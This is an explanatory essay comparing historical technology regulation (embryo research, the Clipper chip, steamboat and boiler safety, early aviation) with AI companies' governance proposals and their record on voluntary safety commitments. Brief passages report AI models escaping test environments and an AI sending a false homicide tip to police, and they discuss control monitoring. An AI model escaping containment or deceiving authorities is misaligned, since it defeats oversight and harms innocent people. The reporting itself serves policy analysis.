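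In 1982 the British government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to chair a committee of inquiry. Few of its 16 members did laboratory research, but one, Anne McLaren, was a leading embryologist. The committee recommended in 1984 that researchers be allowed to use embryos for up to 14 days after fertilisation. An American government advisory board had proposed the same limit in 1979.

The 14-day limit has a biological basis. At about that age, a line of cells called the primitive streak appears, from which the embryo begins to lay out its body. *Are we ready for the revision of the 14-day rule?* explains that until then the embryo can still split into twins or merge with another, so it is not yet clearly one individual. According to *Legal protections for in vitro embryos in Paraguay and comparative contexts*, the committee's scientific case relied heavily on McLaren's advice.

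But the committee could not use biology to settle how much protection an embryo deserves. It declined to say when a person's life begins because it thought any answer would be among the "complex amalgams of factual and moral judgements" (quoted in *The beginning of becoming a human*). Instead, it asked how far an embryo could develop before experimenting on it and destroying it became wrong. Warnock preferred a limit set in days to one based on a description of the embryo, because anyone can count days and check whether a laboratory has obeyed.

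Three members still opposed all embryo research, and Parliament nearly banned it. In 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 in favour of a bill that would have done so, but the bill ran out of time. Medical bodies then set up a voluntary licensing scheme based on the committee's report, and scientists campaigned for the research. In 1990 Parliament passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act, which made it a crime to keep an embryo in a laboratory for more than 14 days. The act also created a licensing body, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA). Its chair and at least half of its members must be people who are not doctors or scientists working in the field.

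A researcher needs an HFEA licence for each project. In September 2015 Kathy Niakan of the Francis Crick Institute in London became the first to apply to edit the genes of human embryos, according to *Emerging ethical perspectives in the clustered regularly interspaced short palindromic repeats genome-editing*. The law already barred her from placing edited embryos in a womb. The HFEA approved the work within five months. When He Jiankui began his project in China later in 2016, no comparable national body had to approve it in advance.

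Advisers to the American government had recommended the same limit first, but the government never made it a general law. In 1996 Congress banned federal funding for research that destroys embryos, and privately funded research remained subject only to state laws, which varied. In Britain, scientists got public money and clear permission, and opponents got a limit backed by the criminal law. The two countries had much the same scientific knowledge, so the difference came from Parliament's willingness to decide.

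The limit had little effect on scientists at first. *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?* notes that researchers in 1979 still struggled to keep embryos alive in the laboratory, and 14 days seemed more than enough. The rule began to restrict them only in 2016, when two teams grew embryos for 12 or 13 days and stopped. In late 2024 the HFEA backed an extension to 28 days, which would require a change in the law. But by then the rule had lasted more than 30 years, and *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule* found that almost every country that specifically permits embryo research had adopted a version of it.

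### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, had designed it so that police with legal authority could still listen in.

The two phones agreed on a fresh key for each call, and their chips used it to scramble the speech. Each chip also sent a block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field, which contained the chip's serial number, a 16-bit checksum for testing whether the block was valid, and the call's key, encrypted with a second key unique to that chip. Two federal agencies each held half of every chip's unique key, so investigators who had intercepted a call could look up the serial number, obtain both halves and recover the call's key. To stop people from leaving the block out, the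 receiving chip would not decrypt anything unless the checksum was correct.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way round this. A 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so a block of random data passes about once in 65,536 tries. Blaze had a computer feed random blocks to a test card until one passed, which took about 42 minutes on average. Someone who did this could use the NSA's strong encryption while sending investigators a block with no usable key in it. The wait made the trick impractical for ordinary phone calls, but not for email.

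The government had plenty of expertise. It kept the chip's encryption method, Skipjack, secret until 1998, and outside researchers who then studied it could break only a slightly weakened version. The NSA made its mistake in the part of the design that gave police access, and secrecy had kept most people who might have noticed it from examining the design. Blaze's employer made the best-known telephone that used the chip.

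A longer checksum would have made Blaze's method much harder, so the flaw alone did not refute the idea of built-in access. Cryptographers objected more generally that a store of everyone's keys would be a target for spies and thieves. Later events supported this objection. In 2024 American officials disclosed that hackers linked to China had broken into telephone companies' networks, and press reports said the hackers had reached systems used for court-ordered wiretaps.

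Few people outside the government wanted Clipper. Criminals could use other encryption, and foreign customers had no reason to buy a phone that American officials could tap. The project had failed by 1996. Outside cryptographers and ordinary buyers could correct the state's mistake because the chip was voluntary. If Congress had made it compulsory, the government might have responded to Blaze's discovery only by improving the checksum.

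The cryptographers were better judges than the government of whether the system would work and stay secure. That gave them no special right to decide whether police with a warrant should be able to read private messages, because the answer depends on how people weigh privacy against solving crimes.

### Exploding steamboats

High-pressure steamboats opened up the American interior in the early nineteenth century, but their boilers often blew up. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) cites a revised count of 2,221 deaths from explosions between about 1818 and 1848.

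Nobody was sure why boilers exploded. One popular theory was that water in an overheated boiler turned into hydrogen, which then exploded. In 1830 the Treasury agreed to pay about $1,500 for experiments by the Franklin Institute, a private society of scientists and craftsmen in Philadelphia. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, the federal government had never before paid for private research. The Institute's researchers blew up boilers in a quarry outside the city. They disproved the hydrogen theory and showed that a slow rise in pressure could burst a boiler as violently as a sudden one.

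In 1836 the Institute recommended inspections, minimum standards and penalties. Congress did nothing until after the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati in April 1838, killing more than 130 people. The law it passed that July was weak. Federal judges appointed inspectors, who had no criteria to apply and were paid only a $5 fee by the owner of each boat they inspected. Many inspections were careless or fraudulent.

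In 1852 Congress replaced this system for passenger boats. The government now paid the inspectors, who had to test each boiler every year by filling it with cold water at one and a half times its working pressure. A weak boiler would leak or crack, but the water would do far less damage than steam. The inspectors also licensed engineers and pilots, and builders had to use iron stamped with its quality. Bernhardt found that an association of steamboat engineers in Cincinnati had devised the rules for examining and licensing engineers. Working engineers knew how to judge competence, but they needed Congress to bar unqualified people from the job.

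Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, estimated explosions, deaths and distances travelled for every year from 1825 to 1860 on the western rivers, where most of the explosions happened. Their yearly figures give these averages for deaths from explosions:

| Period | Federal law | Deaths per year | Deaths per 100 million person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|
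| 1831–1838 | None until July 1838 | 92 | 25 |
| 1839–1852 | Weak | 111 | 9 |
| 1853–1860 | Strong | 72 | 3 |

The death rate fell after both laws, but it had already been falling before them. Builders were steadily improving the boats, for example by adding a separate pump that supplied the boiler with water at the dock, where most explosions occurred. Langlois and colleagues therefore compared what happened after each law with the existing trend, allowing for the age and crowding of the boats. They found no measurable effect from the 1838 law, but after the 1852 law, explosions per mile travelled were about 65% below the trend. They found no similar drop in 1848 or 1850, which makes it less likely that an earlier improvement caused the one after 1852.

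The advantage shrank with time. Explosions were 77% below the projected rate in 1853 but only 42% below it in 1860, because the projection kept falling while the actual rate levelled off. The inspectors may mainly have brought forward improvements that would have come later, though people on the boats in the meantime still benefited.

Langlois and colleagues suggested that federally funded research might have done more for safety than regulation did, but they didn't test this. The Institute's findings also spread slowly. It printed only 500 copies of its report, though it also published instalments in its journal, and rivermen were still arguing about the causes of explosions more than ten years later.

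Officials also made mistakes that working engineers corrected. In the 1850s the Treasury promoted the Evans safety guard, which contained an alloy meant to melt and set off an alarm when the boiler got too hot. By 1855 hundreds of boats had one. Engineers complained that the guards were unreliable and deprived them of control over the machinery, and some tied the guards down to disable them. Local inspectors came to share these doubts, and by the early 1860s they had persuaded their superiors to accept simple tin plugs instead.

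Inspection could not prevent every disaster. In April 1865 the *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi, killing more than 1,500 people. It could legally carry 376 passengers, but the Army had put more than 2,000 people aboard, most of them soldiers just released from Confederate prison camps. Voulgaris's *From Steamboat Inspection Service to U.S. Coast Guard* also recounts the 1904 fire on the *General Slocum* in New York, in which more than 1,000 people died. Federal inspectors had passed the ship a month earlier, although its firefighting equipment did not work. President Theodore Roosevelt dismissed those responsible.

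### The engineers' boiler code

The federal law did not cover boilers on land, and factories were installing thousands of them. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, counts 159 boiler explosions in the United States in 1880 and more than 2,000 over the following decade. In March 1905 a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people and injuring 117.

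Massachusetts tightened its boiler law and issued detailed rules on construction. A manufacturer selling in several states might now have to meet different rules in each. ASME began work on a common code in 1911 and published it in 1915 as a 114-page book. The code specified what materials to use, how to build a boiler and how much pressure it could carry.

Some manufacturers and railway managers fought the ASME boiler code. John Parker, a Philadelphia engineer in the boiler trade, called the project "propaganda for state control of boiler design". He was partly right about where it would lead, because ASME could not enforce the code and the code's supporters wanted states to make it law. In 1919 seven chief boiler inspectors formed a national board to enforce it uniformly. According to the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors, their leader, Carl Myers of Ohio, summed up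 the aim as "one code, one inspector, and one stamp". By the early 2000s, 49 of the 50 states had adopted parts of the code.

ASME describes the safety record of equipment built to the code as "outstanding", though it is judging its own work. Better steel and welding also made boilers safer in the same period, and no study like the one on steamboats separates those effects from the code's. But the division of labour has lasted more than a century. Engineers write and revise the technical rules, which no legislature could keep track of, and states decide whether the rules are binding. A company that disagrees with the engineers can lobby its state government, but it must follow the code where it is law.

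### The industry that asked for regulation

In the early 1920s, anyone in the United States could fly passengers in almost any aircraft without a federal licence. Industry leaders urged President Calvin Coolidge to sign the Air Commerce Act of May 1926 because they believed aviation could not reach its commercial potential without federal action (FAA, 2012). Crashes by careless operators scared customers away from other operators too, and no company could set rules for its rivals.

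Coolidge favoured limited government and knew little about flying. He was the last president never to have flown in an aeroplane, according to Downs's *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926*. The knowledge needed for the Air Commerce Act came from people like William MacCracken, a lawyer and former military flight instructor who sat on the board of a national aviation association. The FAA's *William P. MacCracken, Jr* describes how he helped to write the act and then became the first official in charge of enforcing it.

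MacCracken issued the first rules on 31 December 1926. Aircraft that crossed state lines for business needed a licence and an identification number, and their pilots and mechanics needed licences too. His office also built navigation aids that no airline had much reason to pay for alone. By early 1929 it had finished a chain of lights that guided pilots across the continent at night and was setting up radio beacons. Accident figures from before 1926 are too patchy to show how many lives the rules saved, and aircraft were improving quickly in any case.

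The close relationship between regulators and industry caused trouble later. In 1930 the postmaster general asked MacCracken, by then back in private practice, to chair meetings with the large airlines about who should get the government's air mail routes. Most of the contracts went to three companies, and smaller operators complained of favouritism. When the Senate investigated, MacCracken refused to testify and was arrested for contempt. President Franklin Roosevelt cancelled the contracts in February 1934 and had the Army carry the mail. Although the government could regulate airlines, it was not able to do their job. About a dozen Army airmen died in crashes within a few months, and private airlines got the work back.

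The act contained a conflict of interest. It told the Secretary of Commerce "to foster air commerce", according to the text in Eno Center for Transportation's *1926 Air Commerce Act* (2023), and gave the same department responsibility for safety. The Atomic Energy Commission later had much the same combination of duties. After an airliner crash killed Senator Bronson Cutting in 1935, the department investigated and blamed the airline, while a Senate committee blamed the department's own navigation aids. In 1938 Congress set up a separate board to investigate accidents, but the regulator kept its duty to promote aviation until 1996, when Congress removed it after a crash in Florida killed 110 people. The regulator still depended too heavily on Boeing's employees when it approved the 737 MAX.

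The industry's request in 1926 shows that builders don't always want governments to leave them alone. But the episode is weak evidence that governments know best, because Coolidge mostly gave the industry what it had asked for.

### Are these cases hand-picked too?

These four cases were chosen for their interest, so they cannot show how often governments succeed. A critic of government could easily choose worse ones. In 1948, for example, the Soviet government suppressed the teaching of genetics in favour of Trofim Lysenko's false theories, which set back Soviet biology for years.

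Comparisons within a case are less open to this objection. The laws of 1838 and 1852 covered the same boats on the same rivers. The main difference was that the 1852 law gave inspectors a proper test to apply and an employer other than the boat owner. Britain and the United States considered the same limit on embryo research, but only Britain made it law. Even so, people may remember the 1852 law because it worked, and have forgotten similar laws that didn't.

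It also helps to count both accidents and safe journeys. In 1966 the historian John Burke portrayed the steamboat era as a failure of private enterprise that public outrage finally corrected. The explosions he described were terrible, but Langlois and colleagues also counted the safe journeys and found that travel had been getting safer for decades. Someone who looked only at this long improvement, however, could miss the effect of the 1852 law.

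The embryo case also shows that people who start without expertise in a technology can sometimes set reasonable boundaries for it. Warnock's committee did so with a philosopher in the chair and one embryologist to advise her. Other technologies may be harder for outsiders to learn, but the case counts against generalizing Eric Schmidt's 2023 claim that outsiders cannot know enough to do this for AI. The Clipper chip shows that a government with excellent experts of its own still needs outside criticism.

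In Britain and on the rivers, officials took technical advice from people outside government but made the final decision themselves. The NSA and the Atomic Energy Commission relied on their own experts and kept awkward details secret. Choosing cases by their results would not automatically produce this difference, so it may be meaningful. But wide consultation does not guarantee success. The OSI committees admitted almost anyone with an interest and still failed to produce a standard that people wanted to use.

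## How do AI companies want to be governed?

Some AI executives still make the old argument that a technology should be left to the people who build it. Others have asked Congress for a regulator that could stop their own companies from releasing a model. The easiest way to compare their proposals is to ask who would make the final decision about a release.

### From the 2017 principles to the pacing letter

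In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, brought more than 100 researchers, executives, lawyers, economists and philosophers to Asilomar, where biologists had met in 1975. The organisers kept the 23 principles that at least 90% of participants supported. Under these principles, developers should cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety, and an arms race in autonomous weapons should be avoided.

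The 2017 Asilomar meeting on AI differed from its 1975 namesake on recombinant DNA in both scope and results. Its participants discussed weapons and human values, which Paul Berg and David Baltimore had kept off the 1975 programme. But the biologists had already stopped some experiments before they met, and they agreed on precautions specific enough for a federal committee to adopt. The 2017 participants did not stop any research, and their principles were too general to use as a standard for inspecting laboratories. California's legislature endorsed the principles in 2018, in a resolution with no legal force.

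In March 2023 the same institute did call for a moratorium, in an open letter asking laboratories to pause for six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. No leading company paused. Unlike most biologists in 1974, these companies had customers and investors to satisfy.

In 2023 Eric Schmidt defended self-regulation, but in May of that year Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested to senators that an agency should license the most capable models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous.

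Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, makes a narrower claim for engineers. In a passage quoted by Lawfare, it calls its decision to build a technology it considers dangerous "a calculated bet". It argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, safety-focused companies should be among the leaders. Anthropic is claiming to be better than other builders, without addressing the role of governments.

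Andy Grove's joke about slow governments served as a reason to keep them out of the way, but Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks their slowness is a reason for them to start acting on AI now. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" the automation of AI development. Berg and his colleagues had asked other scientists to stop, but these employees appealed to a government, perhaps because a company that slows down alone may fall behind.

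In September Amodei publicly called for a slowdown too. Some employees were asking the state to act, but in a letter published that month by the New York State Assembly (2026), people in politics asked the companies to negotiate a pacing framework among themselves that outsiders could verify. The signatories also wanted government action but feared that AI would advance too quickly for them to wait for it.

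### Who could stop a release?

No American law requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary review of models before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

The government still has some power. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* describes the administration's use of export controls as a "kill switch" in a case involving Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and criticises this authority as "unfettered" and "opaque". The practical choice may therefore be whether the government's blocking power has published rules.

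Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, compared the main policy statements of five companies. On the question of stopping a release, the companies' positions come down to this:

| Company | What would happen before a release | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The company tests its models, and outside evaluators regularly review its work | A government agency, possibly only through a court |
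| Microsoft (2023) | The company applies for a licence | The licensing agency |
| OpenAI | A federal centre tests the most capable models | Not stated |
| Google | The company attests that it followed its own safety framework | The company, with no clear veto for anyone else |
| Meta | Officials get access to partly trained models | The company |

Microsoft's statement is three years older than the rest, so it may not reflect what the company wants now.

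Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) is the most detailed plan. It would cover developers that use more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. An agency could act if a company failed to publish the required reports, if its outside evaluator was unqualified or lacked enough time or access, or if either found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could fine the company, bar further releases until it fixed the problem, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use.

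Anthropic also listed ways to prevent abuse of this power, such as requiring the agency to sue or barring it from acting on its own assessment of the risk. The second would be a serious limit, because officials could not act if they spotted a danger that the company and its evaluator had both missed.

Even so, Anthropic's position had changed a lot in a year. In July 2025 it was asking only for transparency rules, as described in PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*.

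OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* rejects part of the argument from knowledge. OpenAI writes that the federal government has capabilities "no private company can replicate", including classified intelligence and expertise in defending against biological and nuclear weapons. Officials may therefore know more than engineers about who would misuse a model, even though engineers know more about how it works. OpenAI wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing centre in the Commerce Department, to become the government's main evaluator. Pielemeier and colleagues found that the blueprint did not address whether CAISI should be able to halt a release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's mark-up of the blueprint, adds that the blueprint's most important requirements depend on earlier steps that OpenAI left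 unstated.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejects any review before release. He argues that the United States could lose its lead if releases were delayed by even a month. While training a model, Meta would instead give the government partly trained versions of it, along with technical staff. Officials might learn of a danger sooner than they would from a review at the end, but they would have no formal way to act on it. Zuckerberg's argument about delay depends on how close competitors are and how often testing for a month would reveal something worth fixing.

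### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico obtained a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

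Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Companies could pay their own evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. According to *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* (Neely, 2026), the department would have to ask a judge to block a model. The bill would also override some state laws.

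Anthropic said the bill represented the proposals in its June framework. The bill uses several of the framework's options, but it is narrower in at least one important way. The framework would let an agency act on a "significant" risk, while the bill requires an "imminent" one. If evaluators thought a model had a 2% chance of helping someone kill a million people over the next five years, the expected toll would be 20,000 deaths, yet a judge might well decide that the risk was not imminent.

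Critics of the bill included people who usually side with Anthropic. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) described it as much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from House members Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. The article argued that Anthropic's bill might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today, and that passing it could delay stronger regulation. Anthropic said it would rewrite part of the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

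In November, the second part of Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* outlined legislation that would go further than the leaked draft. The government could block risky training as well as releases, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

### The case for a private regulator

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a frontier AI regulatory organisation, or FARO. The industry would pay for it, a federal department would supervise it, and independent directors would share its board with company representatives. Google argues that a FARO could move faster than a government agency and pay market salaries, which would help it hire specialists. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations also offered market salaries to recruit its inspectors.

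At first, auditors would check once a year whether each company had followed its own published safety framework, so a company with a weak framework could still pass. The auditors would work from a standard set of documents and let the company respond with a plan for fixing any problems before they finished their report. They would then send the report to the FARO in confidence. They might test whether the models were safe later, once standards existed.

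It isn't clear how binding any of this would be. The white paper describes bodies that "write and enforce binding rules", but Walker (2026), presenting it for Google in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, called the audits voluntary. Google's precedents also vary in how binding they are. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) can fine brokers or bar them from the business, but the American Medical Association, also on Google's list, doesn't license doctors.

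A third precedent, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, shows how a private body can acquire authority. It began in 1968 as a voluntary council of electricity companies. In 2003 a blackout affected about 50 million people, and two years later Congress made reliability standards mandatory.

An article in Lawfare argues more generally that AI needs no new kind of institution, because financial regulators have spent nearly a century refining private bodies whose rules the government must approve and can change. Most leading developers already belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which coordinates their work on managing risk, but it lacks compulsory membership, powers granted by law and government oversight.

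In *Governing AI Without Agencies*, Aram Gavoor, a law professor at George Washington University, gives a different reason to expect private rules. He argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies' rules easier to challenge, that presidents keep reversing one another's AI policies, and that states are producing a patchwork of laws. He concludes that self-regulation will be one of the main ways the United States governs AI in the near term. But if courts keep agencies weak, they will also weaken the government backstop that good private regulators have relied on. CEPA's *A High Voltage Vision to Regulate AI* argues that Congress might accept a self-regulatory body when it would never pass a stricter law.

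Companies adopt voluntary rules partly "to stave off federal or state intervention", Gavoor wrote in a passage quoted by City Journal. Maxine Singer said much the same about biologists in 1976. Fathom's *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* warns that voluntary rules can look like accountability and reduce public support for a law. Fathom is a non-profit that favours private verification of AI systems, so it is not opposed to private governance in general.

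### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's name for AI. The other signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, and Elon Musk of xAI, now part of SpaceX. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces much of the text, which commits each company to four layers of control:

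1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. These cover cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from breaking into computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
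4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts.

The concern about break-ins had a real basis, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed cases in which their models got out of test environments (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Amodei called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the steps into law "over time".

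The original text had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists those the companies agreed with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place. The White House says the companies will also "aim" to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance (quoted in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

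The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) points out that a company faces no penalty under the accord for missing a date. Each company hires its own auditor, which sends its reports to the company's board. None of the four layers gives anyone outside the company the power to stop a release.

The administration does make some demands of AI companies, though. In October, Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. The White House responded that it was "not optional" for companies to report such incidents and repair the harm (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*). It is unclear what would happen to a company that refused.

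Some people in the industry doubt that promises are enough. Researchers writing in Lawfare interviewed 49 technology executives and policymakers and found wide agreement that the current system was inadequate, but little agreement on what should replace it.

### The laws that already apply

Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, but California has required large developers since January 2026 to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation, but the law gives officials no power to block a release. New York's law requires reports within 72 hours, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

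These state laws may not last. In December 2025 Trump signed an order intended to halt separate state regulation of AI, according to K&L Gates' *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* (2026). An order can't repeal a state law, so the administration needs Congress or the courts to invalidate these laws.

The European Union's AI Act is much stronger. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission can demand that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers don't need approval before a release, so the Commission would usually act afterwards, and it would act only within Europe.

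Europe also uses a form of co-regulation. Independent experts wrote a code of practice with comments from about 1,000 participants, including AI companies. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in 2025. Meta refused to sign but must still comply with the act.

### Are the companies writing their own law?

Critics accuse AI companies both of proposing weak rules to avoid strong ones and of proposing strict rules to burden their competitors.

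Hashim's criticism of the Anthropic bill is an example of the first charge. Neely credited Anthropic with proposing a test that a court could enforce, which is more useful than a page of principles. But he warned that companies tend to propose standards they can meet, and that definitions and the burden of proof matter more than the headline numbers. He asked whether governments should let a company that might be liable write the first draft of its own liability test.

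Google's white paper proposes a special regulator for threats to national security and mostly existing law for everything else. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* accuses Google of thereby "helping define what counts as an AI problem". Google can fairly reply that a bioweapon and a misleading chatbot call for different expertise. But its white paper also treats training AI on public data as fair use under copyright law, and Google has a great deal of money at stake in that question.

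David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, made the second charge when he called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in December 2026. The regulator doesn't exist yet, so this is a prediction about who would benefit. Anthropic's best reply is that its rules would exempt small companies. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, the thresholds would cover only a small number of developers. Anthropic also raised its revenue threshold from $100 million in the 2025 proposal to $500 million in 2026, which makes little sense if the purpose is to hold back start-ups.

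Regulation could still affect AI companies unequally. A fixed compliance cost is a bigger burden for a company just above the threshold than for one many times its size, and a general slowdown might help whichever company is ahead when it begins. Rules on releases could also be harder on companies that publish their models for anyone to download, because they cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it.

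A self-interested proposal can still be a good one. The aviation industry had its own reasons for seeking federal regulation in 1926, and passengers benefited too. The motives of Anthropic or Google are therefore a poor guide to whether Congress should adopt their ideas. A more useful test would be whether the law a company proposes could have stopped the release of any of its existing models, and who would have had to agree to stop it.

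## Have AI companies kept their own rules?

Several AI companies want outsiders to check that they follow safety rules that the companies mostly write themselves. They have been making public promises about safety since 2023, so there is some evidence of how this would work. Their record helps show whether they act in good faith when keeping a promise is expensive, and whether they are competent enough to notice their own failures and correct them.

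### The 2023 commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) includes promises to test models before release, share information about risks with governments and one another, and protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its owner's safeguards. Eight more companies signed in September, when the White House called the commitments "an important bridge to government action", and Apple signed in 2024. The administration set up no way to monitor whether the companies complied.

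In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no criteria and looked for evidence in what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every criterion. They agreed about three-quarters of the time and settled their disagreements by discussing them with their co-authors.

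OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored 13%, and the average was 53%. Companies did worst on securing model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of them scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, which is impossible if, as it reports, 11 companies met none of the three criteria and no company met all three.) Companies also did badly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, averaging 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they had an arrangement to share non-public information with the government.

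A zero meant that the researchers found no public evidence, so the company may still have kept its commitment. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. In other areas the scoring was generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they didn't make models that produce any. The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspected that the early signatories' existing practices fitted the commitments better.

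The Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in 2023 and campaigns for stricter rules, grades companies on broader criteria. In December 2025 its panel of outside experts gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and five other companies, including Meta and xAI, a D or D−. No company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI that surpasses human abilities. The panel also relied heavily on published information, so both sets of scores may favour companies that publish a lot.

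### How a safety framework works

The leading companies have also written more detailed rules for themselves, known as frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year.

The company first names capabilities that would be dangerous, such as giving someone with basic scientific training substantial help in making a biological weapon, and then tests its models for them during development. If a model has one of these capabilities, or the company can't rule it out, the company is supposed to add stronger safeguards before going further. These might include filters that block dangerous answers and better protection for the model's weights.

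Anthropic applied its policy this way in May 2025, when it released its new model, Claude Opus 4, with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold for biological weapons. That October, it assessed whether its models might cause a catastrophe by acting on their own, as practice for a requirement that did not yet apply. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), who wrote the assessment for Anthropic, judged the risk to be "very low, but not fully negligible". METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed their work.

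These cases were fairly easy, because the company could add the safeguards and carry on. A model that becomes dangerous before the safeguards are ready is a harder test of whether a company will follow its framework in good faith. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic said it would pause training in that situation.

### Promises that companies rewrote

When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it said it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, and it promised to announce any relaxation publicly. OpenAI also stopped using the framework to track whether its models could persuade people on a large scale, and left that problem to its other policies.

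In May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic dropped protection against theft by sophisticated insiders from the security standard that the model would have to meet. The timing made it look as though Anthropic had changed the standard so that the model would pass, though the old version may have been unrealistic.

Anthropic made a much bigger change in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. It argued that if a careful company stopped and others didn't, the least careful developers would set the pace, which might make the world less safe. It also said that test results had turned out to be ambiguous about whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that a company couldn't achieve some of the strongest security measures without government help. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it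 thinks the whole industry should do, and it requires regular public reports on risk.

The argument about competitors is reasonable, and Anthropic announced the change openly. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too. A promise to pause matters mainly when pausing means falling behind, and Anthropic decided not to bind itself in those circumstances.

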